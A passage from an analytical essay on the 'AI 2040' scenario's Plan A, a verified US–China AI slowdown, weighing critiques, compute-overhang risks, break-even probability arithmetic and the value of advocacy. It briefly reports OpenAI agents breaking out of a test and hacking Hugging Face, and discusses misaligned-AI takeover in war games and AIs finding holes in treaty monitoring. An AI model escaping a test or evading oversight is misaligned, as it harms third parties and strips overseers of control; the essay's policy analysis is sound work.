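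This makes it harder to extend the pause beyond 2040 if alignment is still unsolved, because each extra year would give the hidden project more time to catch up. The governments would have to respond, perhaps by searching harder for chips or by letting the open projects advance a little so that they stay well ahead. A full shutdown would make the problem worse, because the legal projects would make no progress while the hidden one continued.

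The estimate also depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of chips. Alexander notes that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that a system that needs a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only a university department's equipment. At that point, inspectors could not find every computer that mattered. The critic in the AI Futures Project's thread thought researchers would probably discover such an algorithm and publish it, particularly since Plan A requires companies to publish their research. Another participant replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, so small laboratories could not do much with it. Both agreed that it matters a great deal who is right, but neither had strong evidence.

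The method is at its most useful in this example because it turns "verify the agreement" into estimates that people can check separately: the share of chips that inspectors find, who has the others, and how fast a small project could move. A specialist in chip smuggling can correct the first estimate without having an opinion about superintelligence.

### Ngo's charge of selective optimism

A scenario has to follow one course of events, even if its authors think many others are possible. *AI 2040* ends happily, but Kokotajlo expects roughly one in seven attempts at Plan A to end in total catastrophe. The authors did consider some branches in which things go wrong, but the main story doesn't show how often they expect that to happen.

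Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. Suppose a plan needs eight things to happen, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all eight happen is only about 17%, though no single chapter would seem far-fetched. But in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recalled that when he first read Plan A, he thought it was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He later decided that the best available plan for a very hard problem would look like this.

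How much this matters depends on what happens when a step fails. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, says that partial or badly executed versions of Plan A would still help, because verification and strong transparency provide most of the benefit. If he is right, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of the exact story, which is lower than the chance of a decent result. The scenario doesn't demonstrate his claim, since it follows a world in which America carries out the plan well.

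The strongest criticism of the format comes from Ngo's *Selective Optimism*, which argues that readers cannot tell which parts of the plan are included because they are desirable and which because they are realistic. For example, the handover to AIs in 2040 could be read as the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or the one easiest to sell to governments. Mowshowitz reports that Ngo would prefer a slower handover and that the authors would too, so the plan's most important event is not quite what they recommend.

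The authors directed Ngo to the supplement on this question, and later admitted in their response to Krier that they wished they had done better. They blamed the format, but still thought it was better than the usual policy paper, where authors can avoid making real claims about the future.

They also disputed Krier's claim that a scenario can easily favour whatever outcome its author likes. While drafting, they often found that ideas that had seemed good contradicted something elsewhere in the story, and they had to choose between them. This is a fair point about consistency, and the missing verification technology is an example. But many consistent stories are still possible once the contradictions are removed, and the authors chose among them, so their reply doesn't answer Ngo's criticism. The supplement is an improvement for people who read it, but marking each major event in the main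 text as a hope or an expectation would have helped everyone else.

Authors can also let other people challenge the story. Turner and Kokotajlo suggest doing this with "what if?" questions, such as what happens if alignment is much harder than expected, if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to build its own chip industry. In a war game, someone who is trying to win plays China or the chief executive. That player has no reason to protect the plot and may find a move that the authors did not want to consider. If a plan's weakest points are the places where people might cheat, a player who is willing to cheat is probably a better critic than a reader who leaves comments. The team had already used tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*.

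Even a war game leaves out questions that its designers did not think of. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a mostly critical essay from 2026, objects that Plan A is only half a deal because it explains in detail how governments can see what everyone's computers are doing, but not how the parties make decisions. If America thought it was safe to raise the shared limit on AI capabilities and China did not, they would need a rule for settling the disagreement. The story can leave out that rule by having them agree.

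### Davidson's dry tinder

Plan A holds back software progress and lets AI improve mostly through more hardware. Inspectors can count chips, whereas algorithms leak to hidden projects. Companies can also get good results from huge models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller models that reason in a form people can't follow. But the plan also lets chips pile up, which Davidson compares to a city stopping a fire at its gates and then filling its streets with dry wood.

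Forethought's post sets out his calculation. In the scenario, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or about a hundredfold in total, and then by about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion that began in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one that began in 2030. One that began in 2040, after four steps, would be 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

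A country that broke the deal could also use all the algorithms regulators had banned, because companies would have had to publish them. More companies and countries would be capable of an explosion than before. Each would know that a rival could become unbeatable within a week, which would give it a strong reason to go first.

How bad this is depends on what would have happened without the deal. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone has very little to lose if it comes sooner. But Plan A should worry someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a shortage of computing power would have prevented the explosion, because the plan might supply that computing power.

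One reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong thought that 600-fold was impossible, because some experiments take a week however many chips a company has, and nobody could avoid every such delay on the first day. This seems right, and it makes the one-day figure hard to believe. But even an explosion that took several weeks would leave governments little time to respond.

The plan's principle of reversibility is meant to address this problem, which Davidson had raised when he commented on a draft. Kill switches would shut down American chips that stopped receiving regular encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips that stopped receiving them from America. The data centres would be in third countries so that destroying them need not start a world war. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim was to return to something like the situation before the deal. He spoke of one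 or two extra orders of magnitude of computing power, which fits a collapse in the early 2030s, but a collapse in 2040 would involve about four.

Davidson doubts that this would work. A country that cheated might use millions of expert-level AIs to find holes in the monitoring, and noticing even a few days late could be fatal. It might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, or fly in troops to defend its data centres. The arrangement also gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach and some within America's, so America would depend on China to stop a European project.

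His greatest worry is that the injured country would choose not to act. As in nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation would lead China to leave American data centres alone, since America would destroy China's in return. China would also have more to lose. In the scenario's 2040, America has 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. If both lost everything except the chips they had kept in storage since before the deal, America's advantage would grow from roughly 2:1 to 10:1.

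Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because robots and chip factories could soon rebuild them. By the mid-2030s, those robots and factories would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia got export controls on its chips lifted, and expects far more pressure against an order to destroy most of the country's industry. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck two economies.

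When Davidson asked what China would do next, he applied scenario scrutiny to a chapter outside the authors' main story, and by their own standard the answer counts against the plan. They answer part of the objection well in their response to Krier, where they argue that any race after Plan A would be easier to manage because the countries would already have systems for slowing down and coordinating. That would help if the deal weakened gradually and both governments still feared superintelligence, but much less if one of them decided to win the race.

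Davidson would instead ban new chip factories and data centres first and let software improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could add chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy chips they already had. He leans towards this option but isn't certain, since software is harder to keep from hidden projects and the resulting AIs may be harder to understand. A participant in the AI Futures Project's thread suggested a similar "Plan A*" and thought that restricting the chip supply alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

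Davidson also worries about China. Plan A lets it nearly catch up with America in computing power and gives it all the published algorithms, so China would be much stronger in any race that followed if the deal failed. But China might reject a less generous offer. Yishan, a commenter Mowshowitz cites, thinks Beijing might accept equality but would never sign a deal that locked in American superiority. Davidson still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

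### What the authors changed

Some of the changes since publication are small. The plan included a heavy tax on AI persuasion, which Krier called absurd. The team answered that they did not love it either and asked for someone to work out a better version. Alexander says the others also asked him to stress that the pace of the slowdown is provisional, and that they would recommend a slower or faster one if evidence in the 2030s called for it.

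The most important change is to the order of events. In the scenario, the deal has to come before American regulation, because America believes that China would carry on and take the lead if America regulated AI alone. By the end of July 2026, less than three weeks after the release, Kokotajlo thought America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, his reason is that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing America would also slow China.

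This makes the plan easier to begin. Congress could require AI companies to use, say, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. It could track chips, protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology without waiting for a summit. These measures would be useful even if China never signed an agreement.

But the new order needs its own scenario, because it changes China's incentives. China signs the original deal partly because it is losing the race. If America has already slowed down, China is losing less badly and has less reason to sign. It might match the American rules out of fear of superintelligence, or use the time to develop its own methods and stop depending on American ones. How long America could safely hold back would then depend on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

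## Acting and advocating on low probabilities

People object to Plan A on grounds of probability in two ways. Some think an AI catastrophe is too unlikely, or its probability too uncertain, to justify an expensive policy. Others think governments are so unlikely to adopt the plan that recommending it is pointless. Someone who gives catastrophe a 2% chance but expects a treaty with China only has to decide whether 2% is enough to justify one. Kokotajlo is closer to the reverse position. He told 80,000 Hours that AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so he sees the remedy, rather than the catastrophe, as unlikely.

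He also argues from estimates lower than his own. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a website on law and national security, he mentioned people who put the risk of losing control at 10%, and said that "even 10% is pretty scary". That may be true, but a government also has to consider what a policy would cost and how much it would reduce the risk.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L. A policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk. On average the policy saves p × r × L, so it is worth its cost if

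p × r × L > C.

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C ÷ (r × L). A government that uses this rule only needs to know whether p is above or below that probability.

For example, Kokotajlo expects the hardware for verifying Plan A to cost less than $10 billion, so we can set C at $10 billion. If we count only the deaths of 340 million Americans and value each life at $1 million, less than a tenth of what American regulators normally use, L is $340 trillion. If having the hardware ready removes just 1% of the risk, a figure chosen only for illustration, the break-even probability is $10 billion ÷ (0.01 × $340 trillion), or about 0.3%.

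A slowdown costs much more. If it lowers American output by 1% for ten years, it costs about $3 trillion. If it also removes half of the risk, the break-even probability is $3 trillion ÷ (0.5 × $340 trillion), or about 1.8%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should therefore buy the hardware but reject the slowdown.

The result depends on L as much as on p. If a life is worth $13 million, roughly the figure regulators use, the slowdown breaks even when p is about 0.14%, and the same person should accept the slowdown.

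### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not put anyone's estimate of p into such a formula. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a model or a record of good judgement, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

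An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but these comparisons don't show whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can model the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to end agriculture by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because they know how frequency falls as size rises. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government.

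Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with training and strong records in predicting events such as elections) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters were close to zero.

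By the illustrative thresholds above, the verification hardware is worth buying at either group's median estimate. With lives valued at $1 million, the more expensive slowdown is worth its cost at the experts' median but not at the superforecasters', so the case for it would depend on which group one believes.

Other published estimates are even harder to use because they don't measure the same thing. Globaia's compilation, *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, notes that they differ in what they count as doom, the period they cover, and the conditions they assume. Serious bodies have still used such numbers. According to Globaia, in 2026 a Lancet Commission on threats to health drew on the 2022 tournament.

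Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether we should trust forecasters because they have predicted other things well. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for a one-in-a-million event. The question is how many forecasts it would take to discover that she is the worse forecaster.

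If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her rule affects only a small fraction ε of events, about 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, she loses an amount of order ε on each affected event, which worsens her average over all events by about ε². Luck also changes the average, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. She would need around 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, for the effect of luck to fall below ε². With the Brier score, another common measure, she would need around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Nobody will ever make that many forecasts, so a record of success can't rule out that a forecaster's 1% should be one in a million.

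The thought experiment applies less directly to Plan A than it may seem. Mowshowitz mentions that Ryan Greenblatt placed second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on predicting AI, and this is indeed little evidence of how well he handles tiny probabilities. But Kokotajlo's estimate for losing control in a race is above 50%, and the thought experiment doesn't concern estimates that large. His success at predicting chip controls and coding agents, however, may not carry over to predicting what a superintelligence would do.

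Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to choose the higher number.

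Their last argument is about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids a company to release an open model, it owes the company an explanation, and a forecaster's intuitive estimate of 3% is a poor one. They accept predictions about milestones such as labour-market change, which forecasters can check. For catastrophe, they want policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make extinction more likely.

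### What survives the objection

Break-even analysis helps with part of this. Most people have no feeling for small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. Comparing a probability with a threshold makes it harder to treat 15% as reassuring, and if the threshold is 0.3%, people can disagree widely about p and still all place it above the threshold.

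The rule also avoids their comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any policy, so the calculation is useless. With a finite L, a policy can fail the calculation, as the slowdown did for someone who put the risk at 1% and each life at $1 million.

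A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, they can hardly be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor demand more of the case for restrictions than of the case against them because they think whoever wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify it. That is fair when the policy is a ban on open models. It has little bearing on spending $10 billion on hardware, which costs taxpayers some money but doesn't forbid anyone from doing anything.

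Another commenter raised a problem that break-even analysis can't solve. To estimate how much a policy would change the risk, a policymaker needs to know what would happen without it. That baseline is easy to estimate for asteroids, because nobody causes them. Estimating it is at least possible for climate change, because a company with no incentive to cut its emissions will mostly ignore them. But AI companies would work on controlling their systems even without a policy, because customers don't want a product that disobeys them. It is therefore unclear what "the risk without the policy" means, which makes r as uncertain as p.

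Uncertainty about r seems more damaging than the doubts about p. A policy with small downsides is worthwhile for any p between 0.3% and 10%. But if r is negative, as it would be for someone who accepts Davidson's argument about chips piling up under the deal, no value of p makes the policy worthwhile.

The safest measures are therefore those that are useful whatever p turns out to be. Kokotajlo's list for the US government includes several, such as protection for whistleblowers, a civil service that can evaluate AI models, and rules requiring companies to publish the values they train into their systems. These would be useful even if AI never threatened anybody's life, because they also guard against fraud and political manipulation. But a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for research would only delay useful products if the danger were imaginary, and so would Plan A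 as a whole. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, says people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and anything like it.

### The odds for Plan A and its rivals

The AI Futures Project called Plan A "plausible enough to aim for" when it released the scenario. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, gives a lower range of 3–15%, taken from a supplement to the scenario. The first range may be higher because it includes outcomes similar to Plan A.

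The supplement also compares Plan A with the other options, including a plan "C+" that relies on domestic regulation without sabotaging China. Hamamoto reports the odds below as a range across five of the authors. The chances of a good result are Eli Lifland's median estimates and assume that the US government attempts each plan from early 2029.

| Plan | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
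|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B, fight China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C, burn the lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D, race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland did not score Plan S, a shutdown. He is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers for the other plans but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The numbers are the kind of subjective estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and all of them come from people who had spent a year writing Plan A.

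Even Plan A, the best option on the list, is dangerous. Kokotajlo calls it "playing Russian roulette with everyone" and puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at 15%, close to the one-in-six chance in the real game. Lifland's table implies a 28% chance of a takeover. The two may simply disagree, or their figures may be compatible, because Kokotajlo's assumes that Plan A happens and Lifland's that someone tries it, and because a takeover need not be a total catastrophe.

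Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said that Kokotajlo had since raised his odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut those of Plan D from 30% to 20%, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute it. The reason was an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 employees of AI companies asking for governments to have the ability to slow AI down. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. Plan A gained only three of the ten percentage points that Plan D lost, so the other seven must have gone to other options.

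When 80,000 Hours asked which part of Plan A was least likely, Kokotajlo said that any major deal with China and slowing the companies down both seemed unlikely, and that complete research transparency was probably the least likely. "But I still think it's good, so that's what we're advocating for," he said. He had told Axios much the same at the launch, defending the decision to recommend what would be good even though the audience probably wouldn't listen.

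### What advocacy adds

That defence needs an argument, since plenty of good things aren't worth campaigning for. Suppose an advocate raises the probability of a plan by Δq, and that the plan, if adopted, lowers the probability of catastrophe by R compared with what would otherwise happen. The catastrophe would cost L, the effort costs E, and the campaign does harm H to the next-best plans. The value of advocacy is then

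Δq × R × L − E − H.

The plan's starting probability doesn't appear in the formula. The table below uses invented numbers to show why.

| Illustrative case | Probability before | Probability after | Risk removed if adopted | Fall in overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely plan | 1% | 1.1% | 30 points | 0.03 points |
| Fairly likely plan | 40% | 40.1% | 30 points | 0.03 points |
| Popular plan that would pass anyway | 80% | 80% | 30 points | 0 |

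An advocate does as much good for a plan with a 1% chance of passing as for one with a 40% chance, but does no good for a plan that would pass anyway.

A plan's starting probability still helps indicate how much advocacy can change it. Suppose a campaign raises a plan's odds, the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it doesn't, by a tenth. A plan at 50% rises to 52.4%, but a plan at 1% rises only to 1.1%. If persuasion works like that, campaigning raises the probability most when it starts near 50%. The reason a plan is unlikely also matters. A well-written report may help a lot if hardly anyone has heard of the plan, but another report probably won't if China's leaders have considered and firmly rejected it.

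Lifland's figures allow a rough estimate of R. If Plan A doesn't happen, Plan B, C+, C or D probably will. Weighting those four by the middle of the authors' odds for each gives about a 35% chance of avoiding a takeover, compared with 72% under Plan A, so R is about 37 points. On these numbers, raising the chance of Plan A by a tenth of a percentage point would lower the chance of a takeover by about one in 2,700.

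If the six authors' work cost $5 million, and a takeover counts as the same $340 trillion loss as before, the work would pay for itself if it raised the chance of Plan A by one in 25 million. Readers should be suspicious of a threshold that low, because almost any project that mentions extinction would pass it. A more useful test is to compare the work with whatever else the six could have done about the same danger. Some of them might have made more difference by lobbying for a single clause in a bill.

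The formula lets an advocate ignore the plan's starting probability, but it requires an estimate of Δq, which is even harder to estimate. Historians can at least count arms control treaties, but nobody has a good record of how much a report by a small nonprofit changes the chance of one.

### Voting, and Pascal's wager again

Voters face a similar problem, and political scientists have better data on it. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that voting can make sense for people who care about others, even though a single vote almost never decides an election. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people. These effects roughly cancel, so a vote can be as worthwhile in a large country as in a small one.

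Suppose a voter in a closely fought state has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and believes the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans. The total benefit would be $34 billion, so the expected benefit of the vote is $3,400, which is well worth an hour in a queue. Voting wouldn't be worth the hour to someone who cares only about their own $100.

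Like voting, advocacy for Plan A gives each person a small influence on something that affects everybody. Despite the small probabilities, it differs from Pascal's wager because individual contributions add up. Many voters together decide an election, and many advocates together might add whole percentage points to the chance of a treaty, whereas additional believers don't make God any more likely to exist. The plan's own chances aren't minute either, if the paper's odds of between 3% and 20% are even roughly right.

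The voter also risks very little. If she is wrong about the candidates, she loses an hour and does a tiny amount of harm. She would be staking everything on a minute chance if she sold her house to pay for campaign posters. People worried about AI would be doing the same if they abandoned every other safety measure to work only on a treaty, and nothing in the argument for advocating Plan A supports that. Gamblers on minute chances usually have to assume an enormous payoff to make up for the odds, whereas the case for voting works with a payoff of $100 per person.

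The comparison is weakest on evidence. Gelman and others can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and decades of results. They also know that a vote helps the candidate it is cast for, whereas a published plan may put people off the idea it promotes.

### Benefits if nobody adopts the plan

A plan can be useful even if nobody carries it out. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that it can serve as a minimum standard, a reason for publishing that he credits to Kokotajlo. Voters could compare the plan with a politician's proposal to ban data centres, gut safety regulation to compete with China, or retrain workers, and demand something better if the proposal falls short.

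By Lifland's estimates, a government that moved from racing to serious domestic regulation would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover from 25% to 45%. If a comparison with Plan A embarrassed a president into making that change, it would achieve about two-fifths of the improvement Plan A would bring, without a treaty.

But a standard that nobody can meet is a poor test of practical proposals. A politician with a modest bill can reply that it has a 60% chance of passing, while Plan A has perhaps 10%. A fair comparison multiplies the good each proposal would do by its chance of happening, and comparing only the imagined outcomes ignores that chance. Alexander's test works better against proposals with no account of where they lead, and he mainly complains about those.

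He also cites the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas lying around. Friedman thought his job was to develop alternatives and keep them alive until the politically impossible became politically inevitable. This happened with floating exchange rates, which he argued for in the early 1950s and the major economies adopted after the Bretton Woods system of fixed rates collapsed in the early 1970s.

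On this view, how unlikely a plan looks today is a poor guide to whether it will happen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington are very good at judging what is politically feasible now, but not at all good at predicting what will be feasible after AI has transformed things. Politicians have often done the opposite of what they promised two years earlier. Mowshowitz says that the US government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement cited an older example, the US ban on alcohol.

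The Hugging Face incident was a small crisis of this kind and came within weeks of Plan A's release. Since then, according to Hamamoto, the team has published proposals for domestic regulation and a one-page summary for policymakers, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. A team that had started writing after the incident could hardly have had a detailed treaty ready by then.

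Friedman's point applies to bad ideas as well as good ones, though. Alexander's version, in which the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready, is more flattering to planners than the original. A frightened government could just as well adopt Plan B, which the same website describes. Hamamoto reports that the authors worry a government could easily turn Plan B into sabotage without any slowdown, which would keep all the dangers of a race and add an early conflict with China. In Kokotajlo's revised odds after the July incident, most of the probability that Plan D lost didn't go to Plan A.

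Soares has doubts about Plan A but sees a different indirect benefit in attempting it. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the attempt might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to shut down AI development. For him, part of the plan's value is that it might fail visibly while there is still time to stop. Governments would have to recognise the warning signs, which he thinks would take unusual competence and luck.

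### Does improbability refute a plan?

Two of the most common objections in Mowshowitz's collection are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. He answers both with "Not with that attitude" and tells anyone who agrees with them to start working on an alternative.

The philosopher David Estlund makes a more careful version of that reply in *Utopophobia* (2020). He argues that a demand isn't mistaken just because people probably won't meet it, since being unlikely to do something is different from being unable to do it. A selfish man who could easily help his neighbour, but almost certainly won't, can't cite his selfishness as proof that he has no duty to help. Similarly, a standard of justice may be correct even if no society ever meets it. If Estlund is right, the claim that China or America would never sign doesn't show that either country shouldn't sign.

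This argument defends Plan A as what governments ought to do, but it doesn't show that anyone should spend a year promoting the plan. That still depends on Δq. Estlund separates the standard from practical advice. A society may have a duty to build an institution and comply with its rules, but if it is going to break the rules, building the institution may be a mistake. Similarly, an American president might have a duty to sign the deal with China and see that the country keeps to it. That doesn't mean she should sign if she expects her successor to abandon the deal in 2033, when the world would have a hundred times as many chips.

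Plan A takes political feasibility into account. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his coauthors didn't want to advise governments to "listen to us and do everything we say forever", which he considered both arrogant and impossible. They looked for proposals they could at least imagine a government adopting, and among those they chose the best rather than the most likely. Plan A compromises further on some details. In the version that Hamamoto read, the citizen's dividend starts in 2032 at $45,000 for each American and averages $1,200 for people elsewhere. Kokotajlo and his coauthors call this a concession to political reality, and he says that in the long run he would want the payments to be equal.

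The plan requires a great deal of governments on AI but rather little of American voters on foreign aid. That is a reasonable choice if the treaty matters most, but it makes the plan harder to defend in Estlund's terms, because the plan is neither what justice requires nor likely to happen.

### When a partial plan is worse

Advocates rarely get everything they ask for, so the value of promoting a plan also depends on what happens when governments adopt only part of it. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting all the others isn't necessarily the next best option. For example, breaking up a polluting monopoly would lower prices but also raise output and pollution, so it could do harm without a pollution tax.

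The AI Futures Project has a little evidence on Greenblatt's claim that Plan A survives partial implementation. Of the roughly 100 tabletop exercises the group has run, about ten started with the United States and China already agreeing in principle to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average. In one recent game, however, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. They couldn't see what the chips were doing, so they kept tightening the limit. Few people could work with the AIs, and alignment research made little progress in several years. Then a new administration let the companies go as fast as they liked, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice.

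Greenblatt could accept this result, because he named verification and very strong transparency as the parts that matter most. But Kokotajlo considers complete transparency the part least likely to happen, so governments that like the idea of a slowdown may drop what makes it work. Kokotajlo's co-authors were less worried during drafting, and some thought complete transparency was desirable but ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Ten games run by people with strong opinions about the answer can't settle who is right.

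Kokotajlo told Lawfare that governments could also carry out Plan A without a way to destroy new data centres, but at greater risk. He also guessed that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster, less than the fivefold speed-up used in Davidson's figures. By that estimate, a hundredfold build-up would still make a race after the deal about ten times faster.

Advocacy can do harm before anyone adopts the policy. Plan A describes a race with China at length, in order to start from how people in Washington already think. Richard Ngo objects that this reinforces the race. A reader may accept the description, decide that the treaty is unrealistic, and conclude that America had better win. Ngo would rather say that nobody can win, since whoever gets there first loses control of the AI. Kokotajlo admitted to Lawfare that Ngo might be right. This harm belongs in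 H in the formula, and it could be large because Plan D is already the most likely option.

### Modest reforms

The effort spent advocating Plan A might also have gone to an easier goal, such as domestic regulation. Lifland estimates that, compared with racing, Plan A lowers the chance of takeover by 47 percentage points and domestic regulation lowers it by 20. An advocate would do better to work on regulation if the same effort could raise its chance of being adopted by more than about 2.4 points for every point it would add to Plan A's. This is plausible because the authors already consider domestic regulation more likely than Plan A, and Congress can pass it without China's agreement.

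The same ratio shows how much displacement an advocate can tolerate. The campaign would do more harm than good if, for every point Plan A gained from the race, more than 2.4 points moved from domestic regulation back to the race. Officials might, for instance, put off regulating until China agrees to regulate too, which is roughly what happens in the scenario as published.

Kokotajlo later came to prefer starting with domestic regulation. This reduces the problem, because advocates who work on domestic rules are then also working on Plan A and don't have to choose between the two. He thinks a limit on research computing is more feasible than people in Washington expect, because some researchers at the AI companies are interested in it.

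How advocates present the smaller measures still matters. Tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers make sense to many people who have no opinion about superintelligence. If supporters describe these measures as the first step toward a treaty with China, a senator who finds the treaty absurd may vote against a chip registry that she would otherwise accept.

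## How people respond to warnings with and without a remedy

How much publishing a plan changes its chances depends partly on how readers respond to the accompanying warning. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. Most of these messages concern smoking, disease or dangerous driving. In a typical experiment, one group reads a frightening leaflet and another reads a milder one or nothing, and the researchers compare what the groups believe, intend or do afterwards. Some of the leaflets also recommend a remedy, so forecasters can get some idea from these experiments of what they gain by adding a remedy to a warning.

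### Judging the threat, then the remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in which people who receive a warning make two judgements in sequence. *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* describes the steps and applies the model to health workers.

People first consider how bad a threat would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility). If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the message, including whatever it recommends. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is a century away won't be interested in even a well-designed treaty.

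People who do feel threatened then judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). A smoker may be certain that quitting prevents cancer but equally certain that she can't quit. If the remedy seems effective and feasible, people deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If it doesn't, they manage their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message. Researchers call the first response danger control and the second fear control, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains.

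Under the model, a more frightening forecast should motivate readers who believe in a remedy but repel those who don't. *AI 2027* deliberately omitted recommendations and included an ending in which everyone dies. If Witte is right, many readers who found it convincing would have looked for reasons to stop thinking about it.

### What a remedy adds

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of experiments on 248 samples, with 27,372 people in all. The effect size, d, is the difference between the average scores of the group that read the frightening message and the comparison group, divided by the usual spread of scores within a group. Across all samples, d was 0.29 in the direction the message recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message scored higher than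 about 61% of the comparison group.

Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, about twice the 0.21 for those without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore accept a weak version of the efficacy hypothesis, that a remedy makes a warning more persuasive. They reject the strong version, that a warning without a remedy backfires, because they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

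Individual experiments vary much more than these averages suggest. Smalec and Klingle (2000) tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. Some participants read that asking for help would be easy, and others that it would probably be difficult. In the meta-analysis, the frightening message has an effect of 1.40 with the encouraging text and −0.60 with the discouraging one, as Witte's model predicts, but each figure comes from only 22 people. Wong and Cappella (2009) ran a larger experiment, with more than 270 people in each comparison, and found that fear had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large one when it was high (0.81). In another experiment, by Ordoñana and colleagues (2009), the warning worked about equally well with and without an efficacy message.

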